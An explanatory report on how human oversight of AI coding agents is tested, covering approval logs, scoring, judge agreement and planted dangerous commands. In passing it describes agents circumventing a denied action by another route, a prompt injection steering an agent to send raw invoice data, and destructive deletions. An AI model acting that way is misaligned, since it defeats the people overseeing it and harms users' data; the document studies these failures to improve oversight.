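# Testing Human Oversight of AI Agents: How Approvals, Denials, Reviews and Escalations Are Measured, and What Their Failures Teach

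## The decisions under test and where they can go wrong

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by acting on a computer instead of only writing answers. Some of the text the model produces takes the form of a tool call, a structured instruction to run a command, edit a file or send a payment. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, reads the instruction and executes it. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe the harness as the layer that puts the agent's steps in order, checks its outputs and limits what it can do.

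Human oversight means people monitoring an AI system, checking its work, stepping in or overruling it. For agents, much of this happens in the harness, which pauses before certain tool calls until a person approves or denies them. Whether the person's decision prevents harm is an empirical question that is harder to test than it looks.

A developer whose disk is nearly full asks a coding agent to free some space. The agent finds a project folder named old_results and proposes the command `rm -rf old_results`, which deletes the folder without moving it to the trash. The harness shows the command and waits for the developer's answer. This message is a permission request, which asks for consent to one specific action. In this example, the folder holds the only copy of last year's measurements, so the right answer is no.

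The case is invented but plausible. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several entries, including an agent that deleted remote git branches (shared copies of lines of work on a codebase) after misreading an instruction, and an attempt to run migrations on a live database.

### What a person can answer, and when

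The developer can approve the request, deny it, or change it, for instance by limiting the deletion to a subfolder of temporary files. The developer can also escalate it, which means passing it to someone with more authority or knowledge, such as the colleague who took the measurements. Each of these is an oversight decision. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that allow and deny are not enough for agents and lists six further responses: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. The paper is a single-author preprint by an employee of a software vendor, but its list is relevant to test design because a test that offers only yes and no cannot distinguish a reviewer who would have asked a colleague from one who guessed.

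Software can also escalate decisions to a person. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), since 14 August new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started with a classifier that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users on those plans therefore see far fewer requests, though Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

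The timing of a decision matters as much as the range of answers. A permission request comes before the action, while a review can examine a plan, a running task or finished work. Someone watching the agent run may be able to interrupt it if the trouble shows in time. Inspection afterwards is enough when the change is easy to undo. For example, Anthropic's automated reviewer lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check because version control keeps the earlier text. But inspection afterwards can't recover lost measurements that had no second copy.

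### Seven steps from proposal to effect

In the example, the agent proposes an action, a rule flags it, the interface displays it, the person judges it, the person answers, the software enforces the answer, and the world changes. Any of these steps can go wrong while the other six work as intended.

The agent's proposal can itself be bad, for which Anthropic distinguishes four causes. An overeager agent pursues the user's goal further than the user would allow. An agent can also make an honest mistake by misjudging how far an action reaches. In a prompt injection, instructions planted in a file or web page hijack the agent. Finally, a misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Here the agent made an honest mistake by taking "old" to mean "no longer needed". Oversight exists to stop bad proposals, so this one does not count against the reviewer.

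Next, a rule has to flag the command. Claude Code has deny rules, which block an action, ask rules, which trigger a permission request, and allow rules, which let the action run without one. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks them in that order and applies the first match. This step fails when an allow rule is too broad. *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's blog post, shows how repeated requests can lead to such a rule. In the middle of a production release, Claude Code asked for the fourteenth time whether it could run a log-reading command that the developer had already approved several times that session. The post recommends allowing every shell command except those on a deny list. The deletion would then run without a permission request unless the list covered it. This is one developer's account, so it doesn't show how common such rules are.

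If the rule works, the interface displays the request. In the example, the screen shows the command and the folder's name, but not the folder's contents or whether a backup exists, so the developer lacks the fact needed to decide.

The developer then judges the request. A person in a hurry may see the word "old" and look no further, even with the contents on the screen. Answering is a separate step because a sound judgement can still lead to the wrong answer. The developer may mean to allow one harmless deletion but click "don't ask again" instead. According to Anthropic's documentation, that answer in Claude Code applies permanently to the same shell command in the same project directory, but for file edits it lasts only until the session ends.

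Sixth, enforcement can fail. The software may lose an approval or run the command despite a denial. In Tallam's design, one component makes the decision, and separate controls on network, identity, device and data enforce it. The action proceeds only if every applicable control confirms. Tallam has tested the core of the decision component but leaves testing the whole design with a live agent to others.

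Finally, the action takes effect, and the result isn't always what everyone expected. Suppose the folder had been disposable after all, and the developer had rightly approved deleting it. If another program saved new files there between the request and the approval, the correct command would delete them too.

### Pass, failure and gap

To score such a case, a tester needs a reference answer, which is the decision that the test's designers or several independent judges consider correct. The case passes if the person's decision matches the reference answer and the system carries it out. Here, the case passes if the developer denies the deletion and the folder survives because of that denial.

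A failure occurs when someone makes the wrong decision, or makes the right one and the system does not carry it out. Poor judgement, a misclick and a broken enforcement step all cause failures, but they need different fixes.

A gap is a case that gives no basis for judging the reviewer. The broad allow rule creates one because nobody asked the developer anything, and the display creates one because it left out the folder's contents. Gaps also arise when a log is incomplete or when the judges cannot agree on a case, for example because two colleagues differ over whether the measurements still matter. Counting gaps as failures would blame people for things they never saw. Leaving them out would hide some of the worst defects, since files deleted without anyone being asked are still lost. These defects belong to the oversight model, which is the set of rules, classifiers and assumptions about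 people that determines which actions reach a person, what that person sees and what happens after they answer.

A decision can also pass when harm occurred. The developer who rightly approved the deletion passes, even though the other program's files are gone. To detect harm, a tester has to check the disk as well as the decision.

Two rates sum up a reviewer's performance over many cases. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer denied or corrected, and the false-denial rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer denied. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who denies every action has a perfect catch rate but prevents the agent from doing anything.

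### What a logged approval proves

Most systems that ask for permission can record the answer. A logged click on "approve" shows that someone's account was used to approve the command, but not that anyone read the command, understood it or had any way to check it.

Two reviewers can have the same approval and denial totals but differ greatly in how many harmful requests they stop. Suppose three out of 100 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer denies those three and approves the rest. A distracted reviewer also denies three, but picks them at random, and so has roughly a 91% chance of stopping none of the harmful ones. Both approve 97% of requests, the same rate Anthropic reports for permission prompts in Claude Code. The company reads that rate as a sign of reflexive clicking, while granting that most of the prompts were probably safe. Determining how much each explains the rate requires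 knowing which requests were harmful.

Automation bias, a concept from research on people and machines, helps explain why some approvals are careless. It is the tendency to defer to a machine's output and scrutinise it less than one otherwise would. It produces errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a developer never opens the folder because no warning appeared. It also produces errors of commission, where a person follows the system's advice against contrary evidence, as when a developer sees files dated last week but still accepts the agent's description of them as old.

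Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more requests. It can occur alongside automation bias, but fatigue builds up over a session, while automation bias can impair even the first decision of the day. To test for automation bias separately, a tester can show some people the command with the agent's reassuring description and others the command alone. The tester can detect fatigue by placing the same request early in some sessions and late in others.

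### Why anyone asks for proof

Lawmakers relied on human oversight well before coding agents existed. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 policy documents on algorithms such as the risk scores that judges see before deciding whether to detain a defendant. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it. The restriction on solely automated decisions is the easiest to evade, since an agency can add a person who approves everything, a practice known as rubber-stamping.

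Green's main objection is empirical. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions did depart from algorithmic advice, but often to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. Green acknowledges some contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child-welfare agency overrode many of their tool's errors. He concludes that these policies legitimize faulty algorithms and shift blame onto the people overseeing them. He wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm, and then to submit the case to public review.

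These findings apply only imperfectly to agents. The developer can open the folder, whereas a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend. But the developer, unlike the judge, may rule on dozens of requests in an afternoon while trying to get other work done. The burden of proof applies to agents more than any particular error rate does.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI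 Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The original date for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the annex covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A coding agent that tidies a developer's disk would therefore not ordinarily fall under it.

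The article requires effective oversight but sets no catch rate or other measure of effectiveness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) counts this among the requirements that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. The duty concerning automation bias poses a different problem, because a person can know about the bias and still give in to it. This duty falls on providers, the companies that supply the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) finds that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

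For agents, the most direct challenge comes from the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). It observes that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and adds that overseeing wears down the abilities it depends on. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. With agents, the user must pursue a goal, follow a long stream of machine activity and judge the safety of single steps, all at the same time.

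The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve plans because the plans read smoothly, and developers count those approvals as success, training favours plans that are easy to approve over plans that deserve approval. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure this loop in a deployed agent, and much of their evidence on declining skill comes from other kinds of automation and from chatbots. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. The distinction is fair, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

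The paper proposes measuring the quality of oversight directly, through review times, rates of disagreement with the agent, audits of past decisions and known errors planted in the agent's output. Planted errors are the most informative of these, because a falling rate of disagreement may mean either that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has stopped looking, and a missed planted error suggests that the reviewer has stopped looking. The paper warns that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without doing the job.

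### The kinds of evidence

No single method answers every question the deletion request raises. In experiments with planted cases, researchers put harmful or faulty actions into the stream, block their real effect, and count how many people stop them. Laboratory studies of review can show what helps a person find the error in a plan or a finished piece of work, because the researchers control what each participant sees. Engineers can check whether a "no" would actually have kept the folder on the disk by replaying recorded requests and decisions through the harness. Logs and interviews from agents in use show how often such requests come up, how people answer them in their own work, and what reasons they give, though logs seldom come with reference answers. Escalation tests and simulations can show whether the case would have reached the colleague who knew what the folder held in time. Incident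 reports establish how a particular loss came about, but they cannot give a rate, because hardly anyone reports a deletion that a reviewer stopped.

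## What to record for each decision and how to score it

If a log entry holds only a command and the word "approved", a reader can't tell whether the developer overlooked a danger or the screen never showed it. The twelve fields in the record below make it possible to tell. The middle column fills them in for the request to delete the folder of old measurements, assuming the developer approved it.

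| Field | Entry for the deletion request | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action and arguments | `rm -rf old_results`, with the user's instruction to free some space | What did the agent propose, and had the user asked for it? |
| What the reviewer saw | The command and folder name, without contents or backup status | Could a careful person have decided correctly from this screen? |
| Reviewer's role | Project developer, code R07 | Did this person have the knowledge and authority to decide? |
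| Earlier requests in the session | 41 | Does scrutiny fall as requests pile up? |
| Time to answer | 2.1 seconds | Did the reviewer have time to read the request? |
| Answer and reason | Approve, "old files" | What did the reviewer decide, and why? |
| Evidence opened | None | Did the reviewer check anything first? |
| Escalation route | None on offer | Could the case have reached the colleague who took the measurements? |
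| Executed action | The same command | Did the software carry out the answer? |
| Final effect | Folder gone, no other copy | Did harm occur? |
| Reference answer | Deny, from three of three judges who inspected the folder | Was the answer right? |
| Versions | Model, harness, interface and rule file | Which system does the result describe? |

The developer gave the wrong answer here, but the second field shows that the prompt left out the deciding fact. The case is therefore a gap, and the interface needs to be fixed.

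### Filling in the record

The first field has to come from the software that runs the tool calls, because an agent may describe its own action wrongly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a recorder, built for an experimental approval interface. It stores each operation with its actual arguments, the resources involved, the observed effects and references to earlier events.

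Their main example also shows why the record should include the user's instruction. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so only someone who knows the original instruction and the file's origin can see the violation.

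The second field needs the text or image that appeared on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents damage files, gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine even though approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Of the study's 290 reports, 31 involved uninformative prompts like this. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises teams in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* to store the full context of a decision before they notify the reviewer. That is sensible, but a stored document proves only that the context existed, not that it was on the screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes cues that were accessible to the overseer from cues that the overseer could notice. If the cue was on the screen and the reviewer missed it, the case is a failure and not a gap, though a bad layout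 may have contributed.

Recording a code for each reviewer alongside their role lets analysts group one person's decisions without sharing names. The number of requests the reviewer has already handled in the session also matters, because an average over whole sessions can hide a steep decline in how often reviewers block dangerous commands. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

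Time to answer is easy to log but hard to interpret, because a faster answer isn't always a worse one. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took a median of 33 seconds with an interface that assembled the evidence for them and 39 seconds with a chronological log of the same facts, yet they approved somewhat fewer unsafe requests with the assembled evidence. Knowing which evidence a reviewer opened helps to distinguish someone who read efficiently from someone who didn't read at all. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose using time to answer alongside rates of editing and rejection to decide whether approvals are substantive. Where the logs show reflexive acceptance, they would rate the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

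The reviewer's reason also belongs in the record. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure instead of preference. A team could offer a few standard reasons, such as "I can undo this" or "no time to check", with room for a comment. Asking after every prompt would add to the reviewer's workload and might change the behaviour under study, so it makes sense to ask after a random sample of prompts.

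The executed action and the final effect need their own fields because software can ignore an answer. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), four of 59 comparable workflows went ahead after a rejection. An agent can also get round a denial that the software enforced, and *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial. If the developer refuses the deletion and the agent then writes a script that empties the folder, the record of the first request will look like a success unless it links to the later action. Someone therefore has to complete the last fields after the task ends.

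Hsu and colleagues list the version details as the model, the harness and its policy settings, the available tools, the credentials, the operating environment and when that configuration was in force. Changing any of these can change which requests reach the reviewer, so a catch rate measured under the old configuration may no longer apply.

The log also has to cover more than approved actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) advises teams to include proposals that people rejected, modified or abandoned, and those that timed out. The design in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) records both accepted and rejected operations, and links the records cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected. A test of human oversight also needs to record the actions that a rule allowed without asking anyone. Timeouts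 need their own label, because if nobody answers and the software blocks a harmful command by default, the system has prevented harm but the case provides no evidence about the reviewer.

### Where reference answers come from

In a planted case, the testers know the right answer because they wrote the action. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally injecting materially incorrect proposals into a reviewer's normal work and blocking them before they take effect. Planting supplies enough harmful cases to measure, which ordinary use rarely does. But testers plant only the harms they have thought of, and they may make them more obvious than real ones. Matched pairs help with harms that are too obvious. If two requests differ only in whether the folder has a backup, a reviewer can't pass just by reacting to a command that looks dangerous.

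Even when a study sets the correct answer in advance, that answer can be disputed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had originally asked for, and the study counts them as overreach that should be blocked. But a participant who approved one may have wanted the extra action, and the original request isn't enough to determine whether the approval was a mistake or a change of mind.

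For real requests, the correct answer usually has to come from independent judges, who should not know what the reviewer answered or what happened afterwards. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of scoring methods for customer-service agents, the human annotators saw only what a careful human reviewer could see, and none of the automated evaluators' verdicts. Judges in that position can determine whether a reviewer decided well on the information available, while judges who can also open the folder can determine whether the deletion was harmful. Both judgments are worth collecting where the budget allows. If the informed judges would deny the request and the others would approve it, the prompt left out something important.

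Scoring decisions by their later outcomes costs less than having judges score them. If a colleague asks for the deleted measurements a week later, the deletion clearly did harm. But outcomes exist only for actions that ran, so nobody observes what a denied action would have done. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, since a careless approval may do no damage if a backup happens to exist, and a careful one may still end badly. Outcomes are most useful for finding cases to send to the judges.

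### When the judges disagree

Judges have to agree reasonably well with one another before a team can score anyone else against their answers. Suppose two judges label the same 100 agent actions. Each calls 90 harmless and 10 harmful, and they give the same label to 90 actions. Their 90% agreement is only 8 percentage points above the 82% expected if both had assigned labels at random in those proportions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

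Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the agreement beyond chance that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For the two judges, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Jarmak uses the same figures to show that raw agreement makes raters look more consistent than they are when one label dominates. The low kappa fits the judges' record on the actions that matter most, since they agreed on only five of the 15 that at least one of them called harmful. If both judges call everything harmless, observed and expected agreement are both 100%, so the formula divides by zero and kappa is undefined.

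Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more judges. The observed agreement is the share of pairs of judges who gave the same label, averaged over all cases. If two judges would deny a request and a third would approve it, one pair out of three agrees on that case. The expected agreement is found by pooling all the labels, squaring each label's share of the total, and adding the squares. Both numbers then go into the formula above.

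Published agreement between annotators on decisions about agents varies widely. In *DiscernBench* (2026), three annotators decided whether an agent in an institutional setting should cooperate, refuse or escalate, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.873. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators labeled 156 scenarios as act, ask, request or refuse. Pairwise Cohen's kappa was only 0.41 to 0.48. It rose to between 0.47 and 0.60 when the researchers merged ask, request and refuse into one label, so the annotators agreed more on whether the agent should hold back than on what it should do instead.

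Some of the difference between the two benchmarks may come from their instructions. *DiscernBench* gave its annotators decision criteria and told them not to make assumptions beyond the stated institutional constraints. This makes answers more consistent, though people in a real office do make such assumptions. The choice of cases also affects agreement. The annotators in *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) agreed on 76.0% of one set of agent outputs and 85.3% of another, with Fleiss' kappas of 0.49 and 0.63, but the researchers had deliberately picked negative examples that were hard to classify. Since kappa also depends on how common each label is, a team should publish the label counts with it. Jarmak argues that no universal threshold can establish that labels are correct, which seems right given this variation.

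Dropping the cases on which judges disagree leaves easier ones, which makes the reviewer look better and hides where the team's own rules are unclear. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, the two annotators had some disagreement on 62 of 120 episodes. The researchers resolved these in a meeting, but they kept the original labels and recorded a justification for each final label. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how agents act under risk, also stores the final labels separately from the individual ones. Its human labels were unanimous on 165 items, had a majority on 67 and were tied on 11.

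A team can do the same by marking each case as unanimous, majority or unsettled and calculating its results with and without the contested cases. Unsettled cases are left without a correct answer, because assigning one would count a disagreement among experts as the reviewer's error.

### Scoring a thousand requests

Suppose a reviewer answers 1,000 permission requests, 20 of which are for harmful actions. The reviewer denies 12 of the harmful requests and 49 of the harmless ones.

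| | Denied | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- Catch rate = harmful actions denied or corrected ÷ all harmful actions = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%
- False-denial rate = harmless actions denied ÷ all harmless actions = 49 ÷ 980 = 5%
- Justified share of denials = harmful actions denied ÷ all denials = 12 ÷ 61, or about 20%
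- Accuracy = correct answers ÷ all answers = (12 + 931) ÷ 1,000 = 94.3%

Accuracy is close to useless here. Someone who approved every request without looking would score 98% and stop nothing.

The justified share of denials shows how much harmless work the reviewer interrupts for each harm prevented, but it depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless requests. Hossain and colleagues gave each participant six of each. With that mix, a reviewer with the same 60% catch rate and 5% false-denial rate would be right in about 92% of denials. A test with many planted harmful requests will therefore produce a much higher justified share than ordinary work does. The mix has no arithmetic effect on the catch rate or the false-denial rate, although people may behave differently when they expect half the requests to be harmful.

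Dropping contested cases can also change the catch rate. If the judges disagreed about four of the eight harmful actions that the reviewer approved, dropping those four would raise it from 60% to 75%.

Filling in the table requires labelling all 1,000 requests. A team could save work by labelling only the 61 denials and a random tenth of the 939 approvals, but that sample has about a 43% chance of containing none of the eight missed harmful actions, in which case the reviewer would appear to have caught everything. Jarmak's remedy for rare defects is stratified sampling, which means deliberately drawing more cases from the groups where defects are likely and then weighting each group by its real frequency. This works only if the team can guess where the misses are, which isn't necessary with planted cases.

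### Discrimination and caution

A reviewer can raise the catch rate just by becoming more suspicious, without getting any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory separates suspicion from this ability. In its basic form, each request gives the reviewer some impression of danger. The strength of that impression follows a bell curve for harmless requests and another for harmful requests, with the same spread but a higher average. The reviewer denies a request when the impression passes a threshold.

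*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", as the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a detector with a d′ of zero cannot distinguish signal from noise at all. The response criterion describes where the threshold lies. One common version, c, measures its distance from the midpoint between the curves:

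d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-denial rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-denial rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. For the invented reviewer, d′ = 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9, and c is about 0.7. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards approval.

Whether that leaning is sensible depends on how bad each kind of error is. The two responsibility papers express the criterion as β. At the point where the reviewer switches to denial, β is the likelihood of the reviewer's impression given a harmful request, divided by its likelihood given a harmless one. It equals e^(d′ × c), or about 3.7 here. With 49 harmless requests for every harmful one, the best β would be 49 if both kinds of error were equally bad. The reviewer's threshold would be the best one if a missed harm were about 13 times as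 bad as a false denial. That ratio may suit edits that are tedious to undo, but for a folder with no second copy, the reviewer should probably deny far more readily.

Among Hossain and colleagues' participants, the catch rate was 45% with a conventional prompt and 76% with the interface that assembled the evidence, while the false-denial rate rose from 8% to 14%. By the same calculation, d′ rises from about 1.3 to 1.8 and c falls from about 0.75 to 0.19, so participants with the fuller interface denied more readily but also discriminated better. This is a rough check because it pools 20 people per interface who may have had quite different thresholds.

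The formulas don't work when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is infinite. Analysts often avoid this by adding half a case to each cell of the table. They also need enough harmful cases for the result to be reliable, and the example has only 20.

### From the reviewer to the whole system

These scores cover only requests that reached the reviewer. Suppose five more harmful actions ran because a broad allow rule let them through, and the software executed one of the twelve harmful actions the reviewer had denied. The system as a whole then stopped 11 of 25 harmful actions, or 44%.

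Fourteen of the 25 actions got through. The reviewer approved eight, five never produced a request, and one ran even though the reviewer had denied it. A flawless reviewer would raise the number stopped from 11 to 19, or 76%. Showing this reviewer the five hidden actions would stop about three more on average, and repairing enforcement would stop one more. A team that published only the reviewer's 60% catch rate would overstate its protection. If it published only the share of all actions stopped, 44%, it would blame the reviewer for six actions that the reviewer either never saw or rightly denied.

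If incomplete logs make it impossible to establish what happened to a file, the final effect should be recorded as "unknown", and the number of unknown entries should be reported with the system's score. Hossain and colleagues' monitor also has a separate "unknown" verdict, alongside "allowed" and "violation", to keep missing evidence from being counted as safety or as a detection.

### How much 20 cases can show

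Twelve catches out of 20 don't establish that the reviewer's true catch rate is 60%. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data. The textbook method, which adds and subtracts a margin around the observed rate, works badly with few cases. It even gives a margin of zero when a reviewer catches everything. The Wilson interval behaves better. For an observed rate p in n cases, its two ends are

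[p + k²/2n ± k × √(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + k²/n)

with k = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 12 of 20, it runs from about 39% to 78%. The reviewer may miss most harmful requests or fewer than a quarter of them. The false-denial rate rests on 980 cases and has a much narrower interval, from about 3.8% to 6.5%. Collecting more harmless requests would do nothing for the first interval.

A perfect score does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So a reviewer who catches all 20 planted commands could still miss about 15% of such commands. To support a claim that software enforces more than 99% of denials, a team needs about 300 tests without a failure.

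Both calculations assume independent cases, but repeated decisions by one person are not independent. The reviewer may have made all eight misses in one half hour while tired, or may misunderstand a particular kind of command and so make several errors for the same reason. The interval also applies only to this reviewer, not to colleagues, because all 1,000 answers came from one person.

When several people each make m decisions, and r is the correlation between decisions by the same person, a standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent decisions is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r. Hossain and colleagues collected 960 decisions, twelve from each of 80 people. With a correlation of 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, those would carry about as much information as 457 independent decisions.

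The researchers handled the problem by fitting a model in which each participant and each scenario has its own tendency. They estimate that their interface cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the chronological log, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point cut to a 3.8-point rise. This suggests that the interface helps, but it may make no difference. For a team with a fixed budget, recruiting more reviewers usually helps more than collecting more answers from the same ones.

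### What to fix before the test

An interval doesn't account for choices an analyst makes after seeing the results. They can count edits as denials or leave them out, drop a scenario that confused people, or look only at long sessions. Each choice may be defensible, but if there is no real effect and the analyst tries five independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%.

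Exclusions need particular care in tests of oversight. Suppose a team looks at the data and then decides to remove every answer given in less than three seconds because those reviewers "weren't paying attention". That might be ordinary data cleaning in a questionnaire study, but here it would remove the approval in the table at the start of this section, along with much of the approval fatigue the test was meant to detect.

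Preregistration addresses this by having researchers file a dated plan before they collect data. For an oversight test, the plan should include the hypothesis, the main measure, the number of reviewers and harmful cases, and the rules for exclusions. It should also specify how to count edits, escalations, timeouts and contested cases. Hsu and colleagues ask teams to set minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, because a team that sets the passing score afterwards can always pass. Jarmak adds that testing a threshold on the same small set of cases used to choose it gives optimistic estimates, so the final figures should come from fresh cases.

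Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analyses and say readers should treat them as exploratory. Studies with an analysis plan can also include exploratory analyses. In an analysis that Yan labels exploratory, participants chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of the 140 standing rules they wrote. A study with new participants could test this pattern as a preregistered hypothesis.

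## Experiments with planted permission requests

In an experiment with planted cases, a person works with an agent on an ordinary task and answers its permission requests. The researchers choose when to replace a harmless request with one for a harmful action, and they record the person's answer. Approving the planted request has no effect.

Airports have used the method for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described threat image projection, a US Federal Aviation Administration system that showed baggage screeners fictional images of guns and other weapons at random and recorded their responses. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the software merges a stored X-ray of a weapon with the X-ray of a passenger's bag. At many airports, EU rules require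 screeners who miss too many of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Riz à Porta and colleagues studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of the planted images, but some of those images were poor fakes. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of 600 images, and the results imply that 34% of the airport's planted images had a badly placed weapon or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons projected onto bags. Screeners who learn to spot fakes can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Similarly, people reviewing an agent's permission requests could learn to spot planted commands that have nothing to do with its task without getting better at catching real problems.

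### Why people miss rare threats

Airports plant threats partly because real ones almost never appear, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did. *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* (2010) repeated the experiment with real X-ray images of guns and knives, and the miss rates were 18% and 40%. The 2010 study also warned participants who answered too quickly. They slowed down by about 0.7 seconds but still missed 40% of the weapons, which suggests that delaying the "approve" button may not fix approval fatigue.

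When targets are rare, people usually catch a smaller share of them but also raise fewer false alarms, according to Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. They become more willing to answer that nothing is there, and they stop searching sooner. Checking identity documents resembles answering permission requests more than searching an X-ray does, because each case calls for a yes or a no. In *You shall not pass*, participants made more errors on whichever kind of ID was rarer, fake or genuine. A test in which most requests are harmful may therefore produce false denials that would not occur in normal work.

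Some misses are slips, in which a person presses the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff gave half their participants a key for reversing their previous answer. When 2% of displays contained a target, people without the key missed 31% of targets and people with it missed 10%. In later experiments with realistic luggage images, people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even though they could correct their answers, so slips don't explain all of the effect. A test of permission requests could measure slips by delaying each approved command for a few seconds and recording any attempt to cancel it.

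The effect also occurs when people believe the stakes are real. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians read what they thought were real patients' scans, and cancer prevalence was 1%. They missed breast cancers that clinicians found in an obvious experiment where half the cases contained cancer.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind to compare people's decisions with those of auto mode, the classifier that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers to code in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and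 the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

The testers denied 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, chance adds little uncertainty to their denial rate, which has a 95% Wilson interval of 11.6% to 15.8%.

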